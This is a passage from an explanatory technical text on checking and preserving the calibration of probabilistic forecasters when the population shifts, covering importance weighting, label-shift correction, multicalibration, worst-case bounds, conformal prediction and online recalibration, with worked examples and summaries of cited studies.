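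A change in the mix of days can by itself reverse the ranking of two forecasters if each recommends an umbrella on some days when the other doesn't. Let $c=0.2$. Suppose F alone recommends an umbrella on 30% of days, when the chance of rain is 30%, and G alone recommends one on another 5% of days, when the chance is 50%. F gains $0.3\times(0.3-0.2)=0.030$ and G gains $0.05\times(0.5-0.2)=0.015$, so F is better. If the shares become 10% and 20%, F gains 0.010 and G gains 0.060, so G is better.

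The choice between robust and pooled training can depend on the mix in the same way. In the earlier example with two groups, the pooled forecaster had losses of 0.10 and 0.40, and the robust one had losses of 0.15 and 0.20. The robust forecaster has the lower average loss only if the first group makes up less than 80% of the new population. A forecaster with the better IP score may therefore have a higher average loss than the pooled one in the population where people use it.

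Calibration rankings can change even when two forecasters recommend the same action in every case. With $c=0.5$, the forecaster who always states 90% and the one who always states 80% lead to the same decisions and losses, but 90% is the accurate risk in the old population, while 80% is closer to the truth in the new one. Calibration rankings are therefore likely to be less stable than rankings by loss or accuracy.

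*TabReliBench* supports this, although it compares different datasets, not two populations for the same task. On 160 classification datasets, the 11 pretrained models tended to do well or badly on the same datasets in accuracy and Brier score, but their relative calibration varied more from one dataset to the next. The model with the best average rank also differed by measure. It was LimiX-2 for accuracy, TabPFNv3.5 for the Brier score and Causilo for ECE. Good calibration on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model will be the best calibrated on another.

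In an experiment in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), the accuracy of three training methods clearly collapsed as the degree of shift increased, but their order is unclear. Ordinary training fell from 81.5% to 14.5%. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for patterns that hold in every training environment, fell from 77.9% to 17.4%, and so moved from behind ordinary training to ahead of it. But its margins of error were 6.8 points at the start and 2.2 at the end, so both differences could be noise. Group DRO fell from 81.7% to 15.3%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary training at either end.

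An evaluator can make such comparisons more precise by looking only at the disputed cases. But if it rains on 12 of 100 disputed days, the estimated frequency of rain is 12%, with a standard error of about three percentage points. That estimate is too close to $c=0.1$ to show which forecaster is better, so an apparent reversal between two small test sets may be due to sampling, as in the Framingham rankings.

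## Checking calibration for a population without labels

When people start using a forecaster on a new population, they usually know the features of the new cases but not yet the outcomes (called labels in machine learning). An evaluator can still estimate the calibration gap there, but only with an assumption about how the new population relates to the old one. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) points out that the problem is underspecified without such an assumption. Each method below uses a different assumption, and which one is right often can't be determined from unlabelled cases.

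### Weighting the old records

Importance weighting needs labelled records from the old population and unlabelled ones from the new. Each old record gets a weight that says how much more common its features are in the new population,

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

and the evaluator averages the weighted differences between loss and stated risk:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\big[\ell(a^*(x_i),y_i)-r(x_i)\big].$$

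The result estimates the average difference in the new population. This estimate is right on average if the shift is a pure covariate shift, meaning that cases with the same features have the same chance of the event as before. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves, under the same assumption, that the value of a general calibration loss in the new population equals its weighted value in the old one.

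In the example of falling air pressure, summer's share of the days rose from 50% to 80%. The weights are therefore $0.8/0.5=1.6$ for summer days and $0.2/0.5=0.4$ for winter days. The old records have a 30% frequency of rain in summer and 70% in winter, so the weighted frequency is

$$0.5\times1.6\times0.3+0.5\times0.4\times0.7=0.38,$$

which is the correct figure for the new population, and the evaluator did not need any of its rainfall data.

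Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because a few records then count for a lot. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Here the effective sample size is $n/(0.5\times1.6^2+0.5\times0.4^2)=n/1.36$, so a thousand weighted days are about as informative as 735 unweighted ones. If only 5% of the old days had been in summer, the summer weight would be 16 and the effective sample size would be about 78 per thousand days.

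The loss of precision matters more for a robust forecaster, because the calibration gap is the largest of several estimates. In the earlier example with 50 groups of 900 test cases each and no true gap, chance alone produced an estimated gap of about 0.022. If weighting cuts each group's effective sample size to 74% of the original, the estimated gap rises to about 0.026.

With many features, nobody knows the two densities. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) estimates the weights with a second classifier, trained to tell old records from new ones. If there are equal numbers of both, a record's weight is the odds that it is new. A summer day should get a probability of 61.5%, which gives a weight of 1.6. An overconfident classifier that outputs 75% would give a weight of 3. The second classifier therefore has to be calibrated too, but the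 evaluator can check this on held-out records because it is known which of them are old.

Importance weighting fails when some of the new cases have no counterpart in the old data. Suppose the new population has 60% summer days, 20% winter days and 20% days in a monsoon season that the old records lack. The weights are now 1.2 and 0.4, and the old records contribute $0.18+0.14=0.32$ to the frequency of rain. The monsoon days could add between 0 and 0.20, so the true frequency is between 0.32 and 0.52. Many programs rescale the weights to average 1, which here would give a single estimate of 0.40 and hide this uncertainty. Before rescaling, the weights average 0.8, a warning that a fifth of the new population is missing from the old records.

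### Correcting for a changed base rate

Under label shift, the base rate changes but the distribution of features given each outcome stays the same. The weights are then $p_{\text{new}}(y)/p_{\text{old}}(y)$, so the evaluator has to estimate the new base rate without seeing any new outcomes.

The forecasts themselves make this possible. In the old labelled data, let $a$ be the share of forecasts above 50% among cases with the event, and $b$ the share among cases without it. If the new base rate is $\pi'$, the share of new forecasts above 50% should be $s=\pi'a+(1-\pi')b$, so

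$$\pi'=\frac{s-b}{a-b}.$$

Suppose half of the old patients had heart disease, and the forecaster gave more than 50% to 80% of them and to 10% of the healthy ones. At a new hospital, 24% of patients get such a forecast. The estimated rate of heart disease there is $(0.24-0.10)/(0.80-0.10)=0.20$. Old records with the disease get a weight of $0.2/0.5=0.4$ and the others get $0.8/0.5=1.6$. Among patients with a forecast of 80%, the weighted frequency is

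$$\frac{0.8\times0.4}{0.8\times0.4+0.2\times1.6}=0.5,$$

as Bayes' rule gave before. The evaluator can now estimate the calibration gap at the new hospital from the old records.

*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) uses this kind of weighting to estimate calibration error within bins. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) uses it to correct the forecasts, and shows that one part of the remaining error in the new population depends on the calibration error in the old population and the other on the error in the estimated weights. In a simulation, the corrected forecasts were calibrated in the new population with either true or estimated weights, while the uncorrected ones were not.

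This method can't estimate the new rate if $a=b$, because the forecasts look the same whether or not the event happens, as with the base-rate forecaster in the rainy town who says 30% every day. If $a$ and $b$ differ by only 0.05, an error of one percentage point in $s$ becomes an error of 20 points in $\pi'$. The old data must also contain every outcome, so the method can't reveal a new disease.

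The estimate is also wrong if the disease starts to look different in patients. If treatment has made heart disease milder, so that only 60% of the patients who have it get a forecast above 50%, the share of such forecasts at the new hospital is $0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.1=0.20$. The formula then gives a disease rate of 14%, when the true rate is still 20%. Newer methods don't avoid this problem. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), for example, also assumes that the features typical of each outcome stay the same.

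The choice between this assumption and the one behind importance weighting can change the answer considerably. Suppose the evaluator of the heart disease forecasts sees only whether each forecast is above 50%. In the old data, 89% of patients with a high forecast had the disease, and 18% of the others did. If those two frequencies still hold, the new hospital's rate is

$$0.24\times0.89+0.76\times0.18=0.35,$$

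compared with 0.20 under label shift. Both assumptions fit the 24% exactly, so unlabelled patients can't settle the question, however many there are. Richer features can sometimes refute label shift, because under it the new features must be a mixture of the two old distributions, one per outcome. They can't confirm it. Knowing why the population changed may help more. A hospital that takes on more referrals from specialists may have a changed base rate, while one that opens a clinic for older patients has a changed mix of ages.

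### Evidence from several environments

An evaluator with labelled records from several places can estimate the calibration gap in each, then consider what the results imply for a place without labels. A forecaster that is sub-calibrated in every labelled place is also sub-calibrated in any mixture of them. If the unlabelled place is not such a mixture, the evaluator needs another way to relate it to the labelled places.

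Random selection is one such link. Suppose an evaluator picks 20 hospitals at random from a large health system and tests a forecaster, trained elsewhere, on the same number of patients in each. The largest estimated gap is 0.03. If a 21st hospital were chosen and tested in the same way, its estimate would be equally likely to have any rank among the 21, so the chance that it would be the largest is $1/21$, or about 5%. This argument doesn't require a theory of how hospitals differ, but it doesn't apply to a hospital in another country or to the same hospitals ten years later.

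The main theory of this kind is multicalibration, which asks for calibration under many different weightings of the cases at once. For a class $\mathcal C$ of functions of the features, a forecaster $f$ is multicalibrated if

$$\mathbb E\big[c(X)\,(Y-f(X))\mid f(X)=v\big]=0$$

for every $c$ in $\mathcal C$ and every forecast value $v$. If $c$ is 1 on summer days and 0 otherwise, the condition requires the forecasts to be right in summer as well as overall. *Omnipredictors* (2021) expresses this as a covariance. Among cases with the same forecast, knowing $c(X)$ should not help to predict the outcome linearly. The approximate version lets this covariance differ from zero by a small amount on average over the forecast values.

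Multicalibration protects against covariate shift because importance weights are themselves functions of the features. If $w$ is in $\mathcal C$, then for every $v$

$$\mathbb E_{\text{new}}\big[\mathbf 1_{\{f(X)=v\}}(Y-f(X))\big]=\mathbb E_{\text{old}}\big[w(X)\,\mathbf 1_{\{f(X)=v\}}(Y-f(X))\big]=0,$$

so the forecaster is calibrated in the new population too. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), it is enough for some function in $\mathcal C$ to approximate $w$ well. If the two differ by 0.02 on average, the error above is at most 0.02, because $Y-f(X)$ is never larger than 1 in size.

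In the seasons example, the weight is 0.4 plus 1.2 times the summer indicator, which gives 1.6 for summer days and 0.4 for the rest. A forecaster who is calibrated over all days and over summer days is therefore calibrated for every mix of the two seasons, including this one. The forecaster who says 50% whenever the pressure falls fails the test in summer, when the frequency is 30%, so the evaluator would find the weakness before the climate changed.

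Unlike importance weighting, this requires no records from the new population, but the engineer has to guess in advance which functions will matter. *Multicalibration Boosting* cites earlier studies in which multicalibrated predictors did as well as reweighted estimators, and often better. Each function added to $\mathcal C$ adds another average to estimate, and functions that single out a small group are as hard to test as the small groups discussed earlier.

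*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) handles a changed relation between features and outcome by letting $c$ depend on the outcome as well as the features. It proves that this kind of multicalibration is equivalent to invariance, which means that the same forecast, or the same summary of the features, goes with the same outcome frequency in every environment. No forecast that uses only the sky is invariant across countries A and B, and an evaluator with records from both would see this. But a guarantee about a new environment requires $\mathcal C$ to contain the ratio of the new environment's joint distribution of features and outcomes to the old one. Invariance across known environments is evidence about a new one only if the new one differs from them in ways that they already differ from each other.

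Exact calibration extends to more populations than sub-calibration does. Suppose a third hospital has distribution $1.5P_1-0.5P_2$, so it differs from the first half as much as the second does, in the opposite direction. If the average of loss minus stated risk is zero in the first two hospitals, it is also zero in the third. If the average is 0 in the first and −0.02 in the second, the forecasts are sub-calibrated in both, but they understate the loss by 0.01 in the third.

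### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can choose a radius, meaning the largest shift to guard against, and report the largest calibration gap that a shift up to that size could cause. This requires labelled old records and assumes only that the actual shift is no larger than the radius.

Suppose a calibrated forecaster states 80% for everyone, with $c=0.5$. The loss minus the stated risk is −0.1 when the event happens and 0.4 when it does not, a range of 0.5. By the earlier distance bound, a shift of total variation distance $d$ therefore gives a gap of at most $0.5d$. The gap is at most 0.01 for a radius of 0.02 and at most 0.05 for a radius of 0.10. If the people who use the forecasts can accept a gap of 0.02, the evaluator can tell them that the gap stays within that limit as long as no more than 4% of cases change, and they can judge whether that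 is likely.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to choose the radius: from prior knowledge, from extra validation data, or by trying several values to see how caution trades off against usefulness. For the employment forecasts, prior knowledge might come from measuring how much the census records changed over each past eight-year period, though none of those periods may have included a pandemic.

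Data from the old population can't determine the radius, because the 2018 records would be the same whether or not a pandemic followed. Unlabelled records from the new population give a lower limit, because the distance between the old and new feature distributions is never more than the distance between the full distributions. If summer's share rises from 50% to 80%, the radius must be at least 0.30. The features give no upper limit, and at 0.30 the bound in the example is already 0.15, which may be too wide to be useful.

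The old data can determine a different radius, the one that allows for sampling error, which is the difference between a sample and its own population. Long and colleagues calculate the total allowance by adding a term for this error, which shrinks as the sample grows, to a separate term for the shift, which does not.

The proposal by Fröhlich and Williamson for closing the gap between training and test results concerns the first term. In exact terms, the set of distributions around the training sample should be large enough that, for the GBR forecast made from it,

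$$\Pr\Big(\mathbb E_P\big[\ell(a^*(X),Y)\big]-\mathbb E_P\big[r(X)\big]\ \ge\ \alpha\Big)\ \le\ \beta,$$

where $P$ is the true distribution and the outer probability is over possible training samples. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.05$, at most one sample in twenty would produce a forecaster that understates the average loss by 0.01 or more. They leave the method for choosing the size to future work, and suggest a similar guarantee for the robust forecast made from the hardest distribution in the set.

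The problem is easy to solve without features. If it rained on 10% of 1,000 independent days, Hoeffding's inequality shows that an interval extending 4.3 percentage points on either side of the observed rate will contain the true chance of rain at least 95% of the time. A forecaster who states "5.7% to 14.3%" is therefore sub-calibrated for every loss, even with $\alpha=0$, with at least 95% confidence. After 100,000 days, the margin is 0.43 points. With many features, each combination has few records, so a separate interval for each would be nearly as wide as "0 to 1".

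The closest later results guarantee something other than sub-calibration. Long and colleagues prove statements of the same two-level form, but for coverage, which the next part explains: coverage holds in the population for at least a share $1-\beta$ of samples. In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues allow a share $\varepsilon$ of the new cases to be arbitrary, which can make the worst case infinite when losses have no upper limit. They therefore learn a region that contains most of the data, allow arbitrary changes inside it, and bound the contribution of the rest separately. Their experiments, which include house prices in new places and text from different demographic groups, compare robustness, accuracy and computing time, but don't establish whether the stated risks would be high enough.

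### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of labels that should contain the correct one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%, called the coverage. The method needs a labelled sample not used in training. With a sample of 1,000 images, the evaluator scores each image as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The 901st smallest score becomes the threshold. The set for a new image contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new image comes from the same population, the score of its correct label is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks, so the set contains that label at least 90% of the time, on average over samples.

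Coverage is different from calibration. Suppose a classifier always assigns 99% probability to its top choice but is right 70% of the time. Conformal prediction adds labels to its prediction sets until 90% of the sets contain the right label, but the stated 99% is as wrong as before. A set also doesn't show which of its labels are more likely, so a person choosing an action learns only the worst loss within the set. Coverage does put a crude limit on the average loss, which can't exceed the average of those worst losses plus 10% of the largest possible loss.

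When the population shifts, coverage falls. Long and colleagues measured this on ImageNet-C, which consists of ordinary photographs with artificial noise, blur or fog at five levels of severity. They set the threshold using 1,000 clean images and tested it on corrupted versions of the other 49,000, repeating this 200 times. Under Gaussian noise, the average coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell from 87% at the lowest severity to 50% at the highest.

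They then compared methods that allow for shift. One allowance, $\eta$, lets every score move by a small amount. The other, $\rho$, lets a share of the cases change arbitrarily. Their main method raises the quantile used for the threshold from 90% to

$$0.90+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.1)}{2\times1000}}+\rho=0.90+0.034+0.02=0.954$$

and then adds $\eta=0.002$ to the threshold. The 0.034 is for sampling error, so that coverage should reach 90% for at least nine samples in ten and not merely on average. The table shows the results for motion blur at the lowest severity.

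| Method | Average coverage | Samples with at least 90% coverage | Median set size | Samples where the sets contain all 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Allows for $\eta$ and $\rho$, on average only | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Allows for sampling error and a larger $\eta$ of 0.008 | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
| Allows for sampling error, $\eta$ and $\rho$ | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
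| Distributionally robust version of the same | 96.7% | 98.0% | 10.7 | 34% |

The robust version adds its allowance for sampling error to the threshold, not to the quantile. Scores can't exceed 1, so every label qualifies when the threshold passes 1. This happened for a third of the samples. The robust version did much better when Long and colleagues predicted vehicle positions, where the errors have no upper limit.

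Long and colleagues chose $\eta$ and $\rho$ so that the second method in the table would reach 90% at the lowest severity. This required labels for the corrupted images, which an evaluator of a new population doesn't have. With the same values of $\eta$ and $\rho$, their main method still met its target at the second severity level for all three kinds of corruption, but every method got worse as severity increased.

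In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) used the classifier's own predictions on the new images in place of labels. They study changes in how each kind of object looks, for which weighting by features is not always enough. They prove that coverage falls short of the target by at most the classifier's loss on the old data plus a term that grows with the size of the shift. The loss is between 0 and 1 and also penalises narrow margins.

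Treating a classifier's predictions as the true labels is circular, because every prediction then counts as correct. Here it makes the threshold so strict that a set contains at most one label, so coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs of 100 kinds of objects, this gave 42% coverage under a mild shift with a target of 80%, compared with 75% for the old threshold. Siahkali and colleagues then replaced the predicted labels with random ones wherever the classifier was uncertain, which raised coverage to 93%. But the sets contained 15.2 labels on average, compared with 5.8 for a threshold based on the true labels. Under the strongest shift on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, the same correction gave only 53% coverage.

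### Recalibration as outcomes arrive

Once outcomes from the new population are known, the evaluator can average the losses directly. If the difference between loss and stated risk has a standard deviation of 0.25, 625 randomly chosen outcomes give a standard error of 0.01. A forecaster can also use each outcome to correct later forecasts. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx and Kuleshov, 2024) proves that such corrections can guarantee calibration in the long run for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent who sees each forecast first.

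For rain, divide the forecasts into ranges that overlap slightly, so that a small change in the forecast never changes its range abruptly. Each day's error $e_t$ is a list with one entry per range. The entry is the outcome minus the forecast for the range in use, and zero for the others. Let $S_t$ be the sum of these lists so far. The forecaster chooses the next forecast so that the product $S_{t-1}\cdot e_t$ is zero or less whether or not it rains. Then

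$$\|S_t\|^2=\|S_{t-1}\|^2+2\,S_{t-1}\cdot e_t+\|e_t\|^2\ \le\ \|S_{t-1}\|^2+B,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible value of $\|e_t\|^2$. After $T$ days $\|S_T\|^2$ is at most $BT$, so the squared length of the average error $S_T/T$ is at most $B/T$, and miscalibration shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

A suitable forecast always exists. If past forecasts near 0% were not too low on balance, the forecaster can state 0%. If those near 100% were not too high on balance, it can state 100%. Otherwise the accumulated error changes sign somewhere between 0% and 100%, and the forecaster states the value where the error is zero.

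For rain $B$ is at most 1, so miscalibration is at most 0.10 after 100 days and 0.01 after 10,000. The guarantee covers the average over the whole record, so tomorrow's forecast can still be wrong. It is also weak for small groups. If the forecaster keeps separate entries for each state, the average error at one forecast range in one state is at most $\sqrt T/n$, where $n$ is the number of cases there. After 10,000 outcomes, this bound is 0.10 for 1,000 cases, but for 100 cases it is 1, which is the largest error possible. The method also has to wait for outcomes, which take ten years for heart disease.

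Calibration alone would allow uninformative forecasts, so Marx and Kuleshov add entries that compare the forecaster's score with the scores of existing forecasters. The forecaster's average score then approaches that of the best existing forecaster at the same rate. Finding the right forecast can be computationally hard for more complicated outcomes. Their practical program, ORCA, searches for it by gradient descent. ORCA has no general guarantee, but it shows before each outcome whether miscalibration might grow.

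Marx and Kuleshov tested ORCA on hourly wind power in Texas and monthly sunspot counts, using four existing forecasters for 1,000 steps each. It lowered the calibration error of the predicted quantiles in all eight cases, by 13% to 92%. The error of the average forecast fell in two cases, rose by less than 10% in four, and rose by 11% and 12% in the other two. (Marx and Kuleshov count seven cases with an increase below 10%, which doesn't match their table.) Refitting an ordinary correction at every step made calibration worse in five of the eight cases, so updating on new outcomes doesn't always improve calibration.

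### Decisions that allow for imperfect calibration

People who can't fully check a forecaster's calibration can still choose actions that don't depend on full calibration. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* starts from a list of calibration conditions that the forecaster is known to meet. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across all relations between forecasts and outcomes that fit those conditions.

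Suppose a forecaster states 10% on half of the days and 30% on the other half, and we know only that it rains on 20% of all days. With $c=0.25$, a person who trusts the forecasts carries an umbrella on the 30% days. Under the cautious policy, the person uses the 20% average and never carries one, so the average loss is $0.75\times0.2=0.15$ whether or not the forecasts are right. Trusting the forecasts gives a loss of 0.125 if they are right, but 0.225 if the two rain rates are swapped.

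A form of decision calibration, much weaker than full calibration, is enough to make following the forecasts the best policy. If the average forecast matches the average outcome among the cases with each recommended action, no policy based on the forecasts has a better worst case than following them. Adding further calibration conditions doesn't change this conclusion. But the conditions must hold in the population where people act, and the old data can't confirm that they do.

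The experiment used a weaker condition that follows from ordinary training. When a network with a linear last layer minimises squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts on average, in the sense that $\mathbb E[f(X)(Y-f(X))]=0$. One task was to set the capacity of a bicycle-sharing scheme at 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 times the normal level, given a forecast of the number of riders. The other was to choose among three levels of investment in Californian housing. The table shows average utility, where higher is better.

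| Test outcomes | Bicycles, trusting | Bicycles, cautious | Housing, trusting | Housing, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same population | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for the cautious policy | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst case for the trusting policy | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

For bicycles, caution gives 0.011 less utility than trust when nothing has changed and 0.019 more in the worst case for trust. If those were the only two possible situations, caution would have the higher average utility when the worst case had a probability above about 37%. For housing, the threshold is 45%. But the worst cases are artificial outcomes built to fit the theory, and the table gives no margins of error, so we can't tell from the experiment how much utility caution would add under a real shift.

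### The methods compared

In the table, "old" labels are outcomes from the original population and "new" labels are outcomes from the one where people will use the forecasts.

| Method | Assumption | Labels needed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Cases with the same features keep the same chance of the event | Old | Some new cases have no old counterpart, or a few records carry most of the weight |
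| Base-rate correction | Each outcome keeps its typical features | Old | Forecasts barely differ between outcomes, or an outcome looks different now |
| Several environments, multicalibration | The new population varies in ways that the known groups or chosen functions cover | Old, from every group | The new population differs in an unforeseen way |
| Worst-case bound | The shift is no larger than the radius | Old, and some new ones to justify the radius | The radius is too small, or the bound is too wide to use |
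| Conformal prediction | Same population, or a shift within the allowance | Old, and some new ones to set the allowance | Coverage falls, or the sets contain every label |
| Online recalibration | Outcomes keep arriving | New | Outcomes come too late, or a group is too small |
| Cautious decisions | The known calibration conditions still hold | Old | The conditions fail, or caution costs utility when nothing has changed |
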